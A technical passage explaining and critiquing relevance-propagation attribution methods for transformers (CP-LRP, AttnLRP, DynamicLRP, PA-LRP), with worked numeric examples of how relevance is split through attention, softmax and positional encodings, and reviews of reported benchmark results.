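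$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

The contribution of input $i$ to output $j$ is $x_i w_{ij}$, $b_j$ is a learned constant called the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer without biases has the inputs 2 and 1. They contribute 4 and 1 to the first output, which is therefore 5, and −2 and 3 to the second output, which is 1. If the outputs have relevances of 4 and 1, the inputs get

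$$R_1 = \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{-2}{1}\cdot 1 = 1.2, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{3}{1}\cdot 1 = 3.8$$

which add up to 5, as before. From the second output alone, the inputs get −2 and 3, although that output had a relevance of only 1. This happens whenever contributions partly cancel.

When contributions nearly cancel, the relevance scores can become very large. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 leave an output of 0.01, so a relevance of 1 would be split into 300 and −299. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs would get about 27.3 and −27.2, but these add up to only 0.09, so the stabiliser removes 91% of the relevance. In practice $\varepsilon$ is usually much smaller. You et al. use $10^{-6}$ in one experiment, which conserves relevance better but does less to limit large scores.

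The bias also receives a share of the relevance. If the inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the bias is 2, the output is 4. A relevance of 4 is then divided into 3 and −1 for the inputs and 2 for the bias. Bach and colleagues counted the bias as an additional input that is always 1, so their total is still 4. But a relevance map colours only words, so it leaves out the bias, and the relevances it shows add up to 2.

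A variant, the gamma rule, gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. For example, if contributions of 3 and −1 add up to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, the epsilon rule assigns them relevances of 3 and −1, while the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ assigns 2.4 and −0.4. The gamma rule makes maps less noisy but plays down counter-evidence. Achtibat and colleagues use it only for image models because they saw no noise in the maps of language models.

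LRP needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses LRP on forecasting models, describes it as input times gradient with some of the local derivatives replaced:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$$

The tilde marks the modified gradient. What distinguishes one version of LRP from another is mainly which derivatives it replaces, and with what.

### Residual sums, normalisation and the feed-forward layer

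Residual sums are linear, so the epsilon rule applies with all weights equal to 1. If an entry is 3 on the residual path and −1 on the attention path, a relevance of 2 at their sum is split into 3 and −1, respectively. Rollout weights the two paths equally, whereas LRP uses the values the network computed.

Layer normalisation needs a special rule. Suppose a vector has the entries 3 and −3 after the mean is subtracted. Their standard deviation is 3, so the layer divides by 3 and outputs 1 and −1. Doubling both entries would also double the standard deviation, so the output would be the same. Because scaling the whole vector has no effect, input times gradient adds up to almost zero at this step. Ali and colleagues showed that, with the usual settings, more than 99% of the relevance would go to a bias term.

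Their solution was to treat the standard deviation as a constant. The layer then divides by 3, and each entry keeps its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use the same rule and show that it also follows from a Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation of a function) taken around zero instead of around the actual input. They use the epsilon rule for subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift, because these operations are linear.

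In the feed-forward layer, both matrix multiplications are linear. The activation function between them has one input for each output, so the input gets all of the output's relevance. This identity rule avoids the failure of plain gradients in flat regions. For the earlier example $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, it gives the input the full 0.993, compared with 0.034 from input times gradient.

Published CP-LRP results may not all use these rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not for the activation functions of the feed-forward layers. Two papers that compare against "CP-LRP" may therefore have tested different methods.

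### Attention weights times values

An attention head multiplies weights by values, and the network computes both from the text. Suppose that a head draws on two tokens with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that their values are single numbers, 4 and −4. The output is

$$0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot (-4) = 3 - 1 = 2$$

and suppose that its relevance is also 2.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so the head becomes a linear layer in the values. The epsilon rule then assigns relevances of 3 and −1 to the values and none to the attention weights.

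AttnLRP divides each contribution equally between the attention weight and the value. The values get 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, a product is zero unless both factors are present, so each factor gets half the credit. They use the same rule wherever a network multiplies two computed quantities, as Llama models also do in their feed-forward layers.

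Applying the epsilon rule to both factors would count all the relevance twice. The values would get 3 and −1 and so would the weights, for a total of 4 instead of 2. According to Achtibat and colleagues, some earlier versions of LRP for transformers did this and so broke conservation in every attention layer.

### The softmax

AttnLRP still has to pass the relevance of the attention weights on to the scores from which the softmax computed them. It approximates the softmax by a straight line at its actual input, which leads to the rule

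$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the score of token $i$ before the softmax and $a_i$ is its attention weight. In the example the weights have relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. The bracket is $1.5 - 0.75 = 0.75$ for the first token and $-0.5 - 0.25 = -0.75$ for the second.

The rule then multiplies these numbers by the scores. The softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so many pairs of scores give the same attention weights. For example, (1.10, 0) and (0, −1.10) both give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the relevances of the two scores are 0.82 and 0 for the first pair and 0 and 0.82 for the second.

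About 0.82 of relevance moves from the first token's score to the second's, although the attention and the head's output stay the same. These figures are calculated from the published rule, not measured in an experiment. The effect has no upper limit. Scores of 11.10 and 10 also give the same attention, but their relevances would be about 8.3 and −7.5, several times the relevance that arrived at the head.

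The factor $x_i$ causes this because it treats a token with a score of zero as absent, but only a score of minus infinity removes a token. A token with a score of zero still receives attention, and if all scores were zero, every token would get an equal share.

How much this matters in a trained model depends on why the scores are shifted. BERT adds a learned bias to its keys, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. Further down, propagation assigns that bias the relevance due to its own contribution, so the tokens' relevance is almost the same as it would be without the bias. A component shared by all the token vectors can also shift every score equally, but its relevance stays with the tokens, so the map changes.

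AttnLRP applies the product rule again to the dot product of query and key, and gives half of the score's relevance to each. The key belongs to the token that receives attention, and the query belongs to the token that attends to it. CP-LRP gives neither any relevance, because it passes none back through the attention weights.

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon = 0$ | Epsilon rule |
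| Division by the standard deviation | Identity rule | Identity rule |
| Attention weights times values | Everything to the values | Half to the values, half to the weights |
| Softmax | No relevance | Straight-line approximation with a hidden bias |
| Queries times keys | No relevance | Half to the queries, half to the keys |

For the example head, the two methods distribute the relevance of 2 as follows.

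| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, scores (1.10, 0) | AttnLRP, scores (0, −1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first token | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value of the second token | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Key of the first token | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Key of the second token | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Query | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Hidden bias | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

### The relevance that reaches no token

The attention weights had a total relevance of 1, but only 0.82 of it goes to their scores. The other 0.18 goes to a hidden bias, the part of the straight-line approximation that isn't proportional to any score. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax has something like a bias, since its output isn't zero when all its inputs are. They regard this relevance as "preserved, rather than lost", because Bach and colleagues counted biases in the total.

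The relevance assigned to the hidden bias belongs to no token, so it is still missing from the map. You and colleagues' claim that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally is true only if this relevance is counted. AttnLRP's token scores therefore may not add up to the class score, even if the network has no other biases.

The hidden bias can also be negative, in which case the tokens get too much relevance. If the second value in the example is −8 instead of −4, the output is 1, and we can assume its relevance is also 1. The values get relevance of 1.5 and −1. With scores of (1.10, 0), the softmax rule assigns about 1.24 to the scores, although the attention weights received only 0.5. The total is 1.74 instead of 1.

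If a head puts all its attention on one token, the bracket in the softmax rule is zero. The hidden bias then absorbs all the relevance assigned to the attention weights, which is half the relevance of the head's output. Achtibat and colleagues note that although the gradient vanishes in this case, relevance still passes through the values. Only half of it does, so after three such heads in a row, a token has an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it. Residual connections don't halve relevance, so AttnLRP may understate tokens whose information reaches the classification token through several sharply focused heads.

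Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance strictly is worse. One could skip the hidden bias by giving each score the relevance of its attention weight. In the example with scores of (1.10, 0), the second score would then have a relevance of −0.5 and a value of 0. If that value is 0 because two parts of the dot product cancel, say 0.3 and −0.3, then with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the next step gives them relevances of −150,000 and 150,000.

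Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen in a real language model. They asked it about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and computed maps for one token of its answer. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, all relevances were between −4 and 4. With two softmax rules that strictly conserve relevance, they reached $10^{15}$ in both directions, and the maps looked like random noise. It is therefore reasonable to accept some loss at the softmax to get a usable map, but exact conservation can't be an argument for AttnLRP over other methods.

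### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues show that AttnLRP's product rule is one reason why LRP lacks implementation invariance. They take the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output and its relevance are 24. The result depends on which two numbers the program multiplies first:

| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
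| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

When a program multiplies three factors two at a time, the factor that enters last gets half the relevance, and the other two share the rest. If the program multiplied all three in a single operation, the rule would give each factor 8, which is also its Shapley value. AttnLRP's justification from Shapley values therefore holds for each multiplication separately but not for a chain of them.

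To see whether this affects a trained model, You et al. built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave the same maps for both networks, as did leave-one-out.

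In BERT or Llama, the softmax comes between these two multiplications, so swapping them would change the model's output. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate invariance for certain operations. The digit experiment therefore shows that the rule's result depends on more than the function the model computes, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a text classifier.

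### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT, using single sentences from SST and full IMDB reviews. The correlation columns show the average agreement with leave-one-out. The deletion columns show how much higher the model's output stays when the least relevant tokens are removed first than when the most relevant ones are, so higher values are better. The deletion values for SST and IMDB aren't comparable because the IMDB test removed tokens in chunks of 16.

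| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They suggest that the difference is small on IMDB because words depend on each other more in long reviews.

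The example head shows why ignoring the softmax can help. Blocking attention to the first token, which is how You and colleagues remove a token, gives the second all the attention, so the output falls from 2 to −4. Blocking attention to the second token instead raises the output from 2 to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 6 and −2, twice CP-LRP's 3 and −1. AttnLRP gives the tokens either 1.91 and −0.5 or 1.5 and −0.09, depending on the attention scores before the softmax.

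But CP-LRP matches the leave-one-out scores so well here only because the values are opposites. If the values were 14 and 6, the output would be 12 and the leave-one-out scores would still be 6 and −2. CP-LRP would give 10.5 and 1.5, so the second token would have the wrong sign. CP-LRP doesn't account for the attention that other tokens gain when one is removed.

You et al. offer two explanations for the error in the softmax rule. The first is that when all scores are alike, LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may not matter at all. This doesn't fit AttnLRP well if the scores are near zero, because its rule multiplies by the score and would give those tokens almost no relevance. The second explanation is more convincing: a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes to the scores, and removing a token changes them so much that the approximation may be far off.

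#### Leave-one-out as a reference

In the deletion tests, both LRP methods beat leave-one-out. On SST the margin is tiny, but on IMDB both score more than twice as high. Long reviews often contain several words like "superb" and "wonderful", which leave-one-out underrates. A deletion test removes these words one after another, so a method can do better by giving them more relevance than leave-one-out does.

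The correlations with leave-one-out, 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, are too low for either method to replace leave-one-out when someone wants to know which single word would change the prediction. They don't prove that AttnLRP's maps are poor or that CP-LRP's are good. For a sentence from SST, a few dozen runs give the exact answer. An approximation would be more useful for long reviews, but there even the better method's correlation is only 0.26.

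The deletion results don't clearly favour either LRP method. AttnLRP leads on SST by 0.04 and CP-LRP leads on IMDB by 0.39. On SST, AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens that matter most. Deleting its highest-ranked tokens first lowers the output to an average of 0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP is better at finding the tokens that don't matter, since the output averages 1.00 when its lowest-ranked tokens are deleted first, against 0.88 for AttnLRP.

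#### Skipping the softmax in some layers

You and colleagues then skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, skipping it in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out to 0.55, slightly higher than when they skipped it in every layer. Skipping it in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation only to 0.29. They concluded that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

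That conclusion fits IMDB less well. Skipping the softmax in the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the highest correlation there, 0.30. Skipping it in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but raised the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67, so the same change can be an improvement on one measure and not on the other.

Small changes in the method also change the SST deletion scores a lot. Skipping the softmax in layers 2 to 12 gives 0.98, far better than AttnLRP or CP-LRP. Skipping it in the first layer as well gives 0.79, which is CP-LRP's score. Since one layer changes the score by 0.19, the gap of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is too small to support a ranking.

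You et al. acknowledge several limits. They tested only BERT, a simple attention network and a toy function, and they didn't compare every available propagation rule. Masking tokens for the leave-one-out scores may produce unfamiliar inputs. They don't propose a remedy. Their results are strong evidence that the softmax rule affects the map, but weaker evidence about which method is better for a different model.

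### The case for AttnLRP

AttnLRP clearly outperforms the other methods on Llama 2. Achtibat and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version to classify IMDB reviews and to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They measured the area between the two deletion curves, where higher is better. Gradient-weighted rollout is a later version of Chefer and colleagues' method that leaves out LRP.

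| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The reported uncertainties are about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia, so the lead over CP-LRP isn't noise. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and might have done better with more.

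On IMDB, this is the opposite of the result for BERT, where CP-LRP led. Llama is larger than BERT, and its feed-forward layers, unlike BERT's, multiply computed vectors by each other. Part of AttnLRP's advantage may therefore come from its product rule in those layers rather than from how it handles the softmax in attention. The tests on the two models also removed tokens in different ways.

A question-answering test supports the same conclusion. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the token ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer in the text. For Flan-T5-XL, a model with standard attention, AttnLRP scored 0.94 and CP-LRP 0.91. For Mixtral 8x7b, the scores were 0.96 and 0.50. Each Mixtral layer has several alternative feed-forward networks and an extra softmax that weights them, and they attribute the large gap to these nonlinear parts. The test measures plausibility more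 than faithfulness because, as they acknowledge, a model may also rely on words outside the answer.

The AttnLRP paper's main objection to CP-LRP is that it can't assign any relevance to queries and keys, so it misses the effect of a word that directs attention to another word. In a head where "very" directs attention to "slow", CP-LRP would assign relevance only to the value of "slow", whereas AttnLRP would also assign some to the query from "very".

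CP-LRP and AttnLRP produced different maps for the Mount Everest question. CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker and highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts", which have no obvious connection to the answer. AttnLRP put the most relevance on the correct token. That makes its map more plausible, but a single example without a removal test can't show that the model ignored the other words.

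AttnLRP also produces relevances for units inside the network. In the language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues used these relevances to find a unit that helped predict "Arctic" as the home of the ice bear. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another unit connected with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the units influence the output, but not how much the first one contributed to the original prediction, because they changed both at once.

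For image models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax if speed matters. On one such model, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP scored 6.06 when both used the gamma rule, so the softmax rule seems to add little there. It is still unclear whether the rule adds much for a text classifier with standard attention. Each map requires only one backward pass, so it would be sensible to compute both for a new model and run a deletion test on that model.

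### One rule per operation

Until recently, applying LRP to a new kind of transformer meant rewriting part of its code. The AttnLRP software supports Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and a few other families, with a separate modified copy of the model for each. DynamicLRP, introduced in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), is designed to avoid this rewriting. It has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them to the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

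The record that software keeps for computing gradients doesn't contain everything LRP needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both $a$ and $b$, so the software doesn't need to store their values, but LRP needs those values to divide the relevance between them. When DynamicLRP reaches such a sum, it postpones dividing the relevance and continues backward until it finds stored values. It then recomputes $a$ and $b$ from them and completes the postponed steps.

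Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models, including small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and found that DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the models' 31,465 operations. This is a practical advance, but it shows only that the software can produce a map for these models, not that the map is faithful.

DynamicLRP also isn't simply AttnLRP in a more convenient form, because it divides sums by absolute size:

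$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_{a+b}, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_{a+b}$$

To divide a relevance of 2 between inputs of 3 and −1, the epsilon rule assigns them 3 and −1, while this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. It conserves relevance and never produces the huge values that come from cancellation. But it gives −1 positive relevance even though −1 lowered the sum. If a residual connection carries evidence for "negative" and the attention output weakens it, the tokens that contributed to the attention output could look like further evidence for "negative".

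The tests on text used question answering. To measure faithfulness, Lee and Millan Arias counted how often the most relevant token was part of the model's own answer. This happened for 97.5% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 98.6% with Flan-T5-large. High scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because these models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the text, so a map that highlighted only the chosen start token would score 100%.

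Lee and Millan Arias also ran deletion tests on an image transformer, where DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 and a random map scored −0.02. DynamicLRP skipped the softmax here and passed relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention block, so the result isn't evidence for or against AttnLRP's softmax rule. Lee and Millan Arias ran no deletion tests on text, so their tests don't show how the absolute-value rule affects the maps of a sentiment or topic classifier.

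## Relevance assigned to positional encodings

A BERT model adds a position vector to the embedding of "slow", and a Llama model rotates the query and key of "slow" in every layer. AttnLRP and CP-LRP don't assign relevance to either the vector or the rotation. At NeurIPS 2025, Bakish and colleagues argued that earlier versions of LRP therefore violate conservation and miss an important kind of relevance. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), adds rules for positional encodings and uses AttnLRP's rules for the rest of the network.

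### Tokens paired with positions

Earlier methods treat a text of $L$ tokens as a list of embeddings, $E_1, \dots, E_L$. Bakish and colleagues replace each embedding with a pair:

$$\mathcal{S} = \big\{\big(E_i, (P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K})\big) : i = 1, \dots, L\big\}$$

Here $P_{i,k}$ is the positional encoding of token $i$ in layer $k$, and $K$ is the number of layers. The token's semantic relevance is the relevance that ends on $E_i$, and its positional relevance is the relevance that ends on $P_{i,1}, \dots, P_{i,K}$. Relevance that reaches any $P_{i,k}$ stays there and is not propagated further.

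BERT adds its position vectors only once, before the first layer, so each token needs only one store for positional relevance. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rotates queries and keys in each of its 32 layers, so a token such as "slow" would have one embedding and 32 stores. PA-LRP sums the relevance of the embedding and the stores at the end, so the map still shows one colour per token. The method doesn't change the model's predictions, and a map takes about as long to compute as one backward pass.

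### Added encodings

For a model like BERT, the vector that enters the first layer is $z_i = E_i + P_i$. PA-LRP applies the epsilon rule to this sum, entry by entry:

$$R(E_i) = \frac{E_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i), \qquad R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

Suppose one entry of the embedding is 3, the same entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8. The relevance is split in proportion to the two values, so the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. The same rule works for position vectors made from sines and cosines. PA-LRP treats the computed values as if they came from a lookup table, so it doesn't have to pass relevance back through a sine function.

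If the position entry is −1 instead, the sum is 2. The embedding then gets $\tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 8 = 12$ and the position gets $\tfrac{-1}{2} \cdot 8 = -4$, which still add up to 8.

The first of the preprint's three lemmas states that, for this kind of model, a map violates conservation if it leaves out the relevance of the position vectors. In the proof, the total is $\sum_i \big(R(E_i) + R(P_i)\big)$, so the semantic relevance alone differs from it by $\sum_i R(P_i)$. The lemma is correct unless the positional relevances sum to zero.

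However, the lemma applies only to a method that splits the relevance at the addition and then discards part of it. A method can instead stop one step earlier and assign the whole relevance of $z_i$ to token $i$. In both examples the token then gets 8, and no relevance is lost. PA-LRP would also give it 8 if it added semantic and positional relevance with their signs. So for added encodings, the split shows how much of a token's score came through its position vector, but the split alone doesn't change the colours of the map.

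### RoPE

In a Llama model, positional relevance has to go to the rotations. Let $M_{i,k}$ be the rotation matrix for token $i$ in layer $k$, so that the rotated query is $\tilde{q}_i = M_{i,k}\,q_i$ and the rotated key is $\tilde{k}_i = M_{i,k}\,k_i$. PA-LRP then works in these steps:

1. AttnLRP's softmax rule gives each attention score a relevance.
2. The product rule gives half of that to the rotated query and half to the rotated key.
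3. Each of these is again a product, of a rotation matrix and an unrotated vector, so the rotation gets half of what arrived.
4. The halves from the query and the key together form the token's positional relevance in that layer:

$$R(M_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{k}_i)$$

The attention head in the section on AttnLRP had an output relevance of 2 and attention scores of 1.10 and 0. AttnLRP assigned 0.41 each to the first token's key and the attending token's query. If the head uses RoPE, PA-LRP assigns about 0.21 each to the first token's position and the attending token's position. The values contribute nothing to positional relevance, because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

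PA-LRP also inherits the oddities of the softmax rule. With the equivalent scores of 0 and −1.10, the second token's position would get the 0.21 and the first token's would get nothing. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that they did not revisit the existing LRP rules. Switching to CP-LRP would not avoid the problem, because it passes no relevance to queries and keys and would leave every store empty.

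The share of one half also depends on how a programmer writes the attention score, just as the order of multiplication mattered in the $x_1x_2x_3$ example from You and colleagues. Llama's code rotates the query and the key separately, so the rotations get half of the score's relevance. The same score can be written as $q_i \cdot (M_{j-i}\,k_j)$, where a single matrix rotates the key by the difference in position (the layer index is omitted). With that grouping, the query gets half, and the key and the rotation get a quarter each. The model and its prediction would be the same, but the positional relevance would halve. It would also belong to a distance between two tokens, so PA-LRP would need a further rule to assign it to one of them.

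#### Conservation with RoPE

The second lemma states that these rules satisfy conservation. Its proof assumes that standard LRP already conserves relevance, so that the semantic relevance alone adds up to the class score. It concludes that semantic and positional relevance together add up to the class score. Both can be true only if the positional relevance sums to zero.

The method can be read in two ways, which give different totals for the example head. If the unrotated query and key get only the halves left over, the values get 1, the query and key 0.41, the positions 0.41 and the hidden bias 0.18. These add up to 2, so conservation holds as far as it does in AttnLRP. But the semantic relevance is then lower than AttnLRP's, although Bakish and colleagues write that they use AttnLRP's rules for the non-positional part. If they instead keep AttnLRP's semantic relevance unchanged, the query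 and key still get 0.82 and the positions add 0.41, for a total of 2.41.

On either reading, AttnLRP loses no relevance to position here, because it treats the rotation as fixed and passes all relevance on to the query and key. The criticism that earlier methods violate conservation therefore applies to added encodings, as the preprint's list of contributions also states. For Llama-type models, the disagreement is about whether some of the relevance that reaches queries and keys should count as positional.

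### ALiBi

ALiBi adds a penalty $p_{ij} = -m(i-j)$ to the attention score. PA-LRP divides the score's relevance between the dot product and the penalty with the epsilon rule, as it does for added encodings. If the dot product is 3, the penalty is −1 and the score's relevance is 8, the dot product would again receive 12 and the penalty −4.

The penalty belongs to two positions, so PA-LRP divides its relevance once more. The slope $m$ is a constant and gets nothing. Treating $i-j$ as the sum of $i$ and $-j$ gives

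$$R(i) = \frac{i}{i-j}\,R(p_{ij}), \qquad R(j) = \frac{-j}{i-j}\,R(p_{ij})$$

The preprint omits the minus sign in the second formula, probably by mistake, since the two shares don't add up to $R(p_{ij})$ without it.

Even with the sign corrected, the rule assigns positional relevance that grows in magnitude later in the text. If the penalty has a relevance of 1, tokens at positions 4 and 3 get 4 and −3, while tokens at positions 104 and 103 get 104 and −103. The head applies the same penalty in both cases because ALiBi was designed to depend only on distance. The end of a long review could therefore look important merely because of its position. Giving half of the penalty's relevance to each position would avoid this. The reported experiments don't include a model with ALiBi, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

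#### The two-token example

The third lemma states that existing LRP rules have low faithfulness when a prediction depends on position. Its proof is an example with one ALiBi attention layer and two tokens. The query and key matrices are zero, so the words have no influence on the attention scores. The value matrix is zero as well, but the value layer has a bias $b$, so both tokens have the value $b$. The example adds the distance to the score instead of subtracting it, with a slope of 1. The second token then attends to the first with a weight of 1 and to itself with a weight of 0, and its output is

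$$1 \cdot b + 0 \cdot b = b$$

When every path from a classifier's output back to the words goes through a matrix of zeros, AttnLRP produces a blank map, but PA-LRP can still assign relevance to the positions.

The example leaves out the softmax, though. With it, scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is $0.73b + 0.27b = b$. The output is $b$ at any distance, because the weights sum to one and both values are $b$. It depends on neither the words nor their positions, so a blank map is correct. PA-LRP would also produce one, because the product rule gives the weights relevances of $0.73 \cdot b/2$ and $0.27 \cdot b/2$, which make the bracket in the softmax rule zero for both.

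Even without the softmax, the output for a two-token text is always the same, since the tokens are always one place apart. The output varies only with the length of the text. With three tokens, the last output would be $2b + b = 3b$.

A narrower point still holds for ALiBi: AttnLRP's map can omit relevance that reaches the position penalties. Giving the two tokens different values shows this without dropping the softmax. If the earlier head has values of 4 and −4, and its attention scores of 0 and −1.10 consist entirely of ALiBi penalties, its output is 2. Without the penalties, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 0. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the values. Another 0.82 reaches the penalised score, but the query and key contributed nothing to that score and can't receive it, so it is missing from the map. PA-LRP can assign it to the positions.

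The loss is partial, since the values still put the two tokens in the right order and AttnLRP's map is far from blank. The example also has no direct counterpart in a RoPE model, where zero queries and keys give attention scores of zero at any distance.

### Adding only the positive parts

PA-LRP's final score for a token combines the semantic relevance with the positional relevance from all layers:

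$$R_i = \sum_{d} R(E_i)[d]^{+} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{d'} R(P_{i,k})[d']^{+}$$

The plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. In the example with an embedding entry of 3 and a position entry of −1, the shares were 12 and −4, so the final score is 12, although the relevance to be divided was 8. The map no longer conserves the total, even where the rules before this step do. A method that ignored the position entry would also give 12, so in this case PA-LRP has the same error described in the first lemma.

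An entry with negative relevance, which counts against the class, can also make the token look like evidence for the class. If the relevance of the sum is −8, the shares are −12 and 4, and the final score is 4.

The absolute-value rule that Lee and Millan Arias use for sums would avoid both problems, though it also credits entries that lowered the sum. For example, with entries of 3 and −1, it splits a relevance of 8 into 6 and 2, and a relevance of −8 into −6 and −2. The positive parts total 8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

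For RoPE, the sum over layers matters more. If a token's position has a relevance of 2 in one layer and −2 in another, the two cancel in a plain sum but count as 2 here. With 32 layers, this can happen many times, so positional relevance can build up from effects that mostly offset each other. Semantic relevance does not build up this way because it is taken only at the input, where contributions through different layers have already been added with their signs. The formula has no weight for balancing the two parts.

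It is also unclear whether the positive parts are taken from vector entries or matrix entries. A rotation matrix for vectors of length $D$ has $D^2$ entries, but the published rule sets its relevance equal to a vector with $D$ entries. Suppose a rotation has a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, and both entries of the query are 5. The first rotated entry is $4 - 3 = 1$. If its relevance is 1, the rotation receives half of it, 0.5, which splits into 2 for the cosine and −1.5 for the sine. Taking the positive part of the vector entry gives 0.5, while taking it for each matrix entry gives a total of 2.

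### Results on film reviews

Bakish and colleagues tested the method on three models they fine-tuned on IMDB reviews: the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a quantised version of it (which stores each parameter with fewer bits) and TinyLlama, a much smaller model of the same design. They compared AttnLRP's maps with maps of positional relevance alone and with the combined maps. Higher AUAC and lower AU-MSE are better. The values are from the June 2025 preprint.

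| Model | Map | AUAC, generation | AU-MSE, generation | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| | Combined | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Llama 2 7B, quantised | AttnLRP | 0.774 | 11.348 | 0.767 | 10.067 |
| | Position only | 0.758 | 10.730 | 0.758 | 10.774 |
| | Combined | 0.785 | 10.137 | 0.778 | 9.685 |
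| TinyLlama | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 | 0.792 | 4.030 |
| | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 | 0.788 | 3.947 |
| | Combined | 0.806 | 4.915 | 0.805 | 4.082 |

The combined maps beat AttnLRP in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception is AU-MSE under pruning for TinyLlama, where AttnLRP is slightly ahead, with 4.030 against 4.082, although the preprint states that PA-LRP scores better on all metrics. The clearest gains are in AU-MSE under generation, with 14.5% for Llama 2, about 10.7% for its quantised version and about 39% for TinyLlama. The preprint states a gain of 51.41% for TinyLlama, but that figure matches the position-only map.

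The gains in AUAC are small, between 0.003 and 0.017. The preprint gives no error estimates, so one can't tell whether a gain of 0.003 is just noise. Eleven wins in twelve tests are unlikely to be pure chance, but the tests aren't independent, because two of the models are nearly the same and generation and pruning are two versions of one test. The comparison also lacks a random map and CP-LRP.

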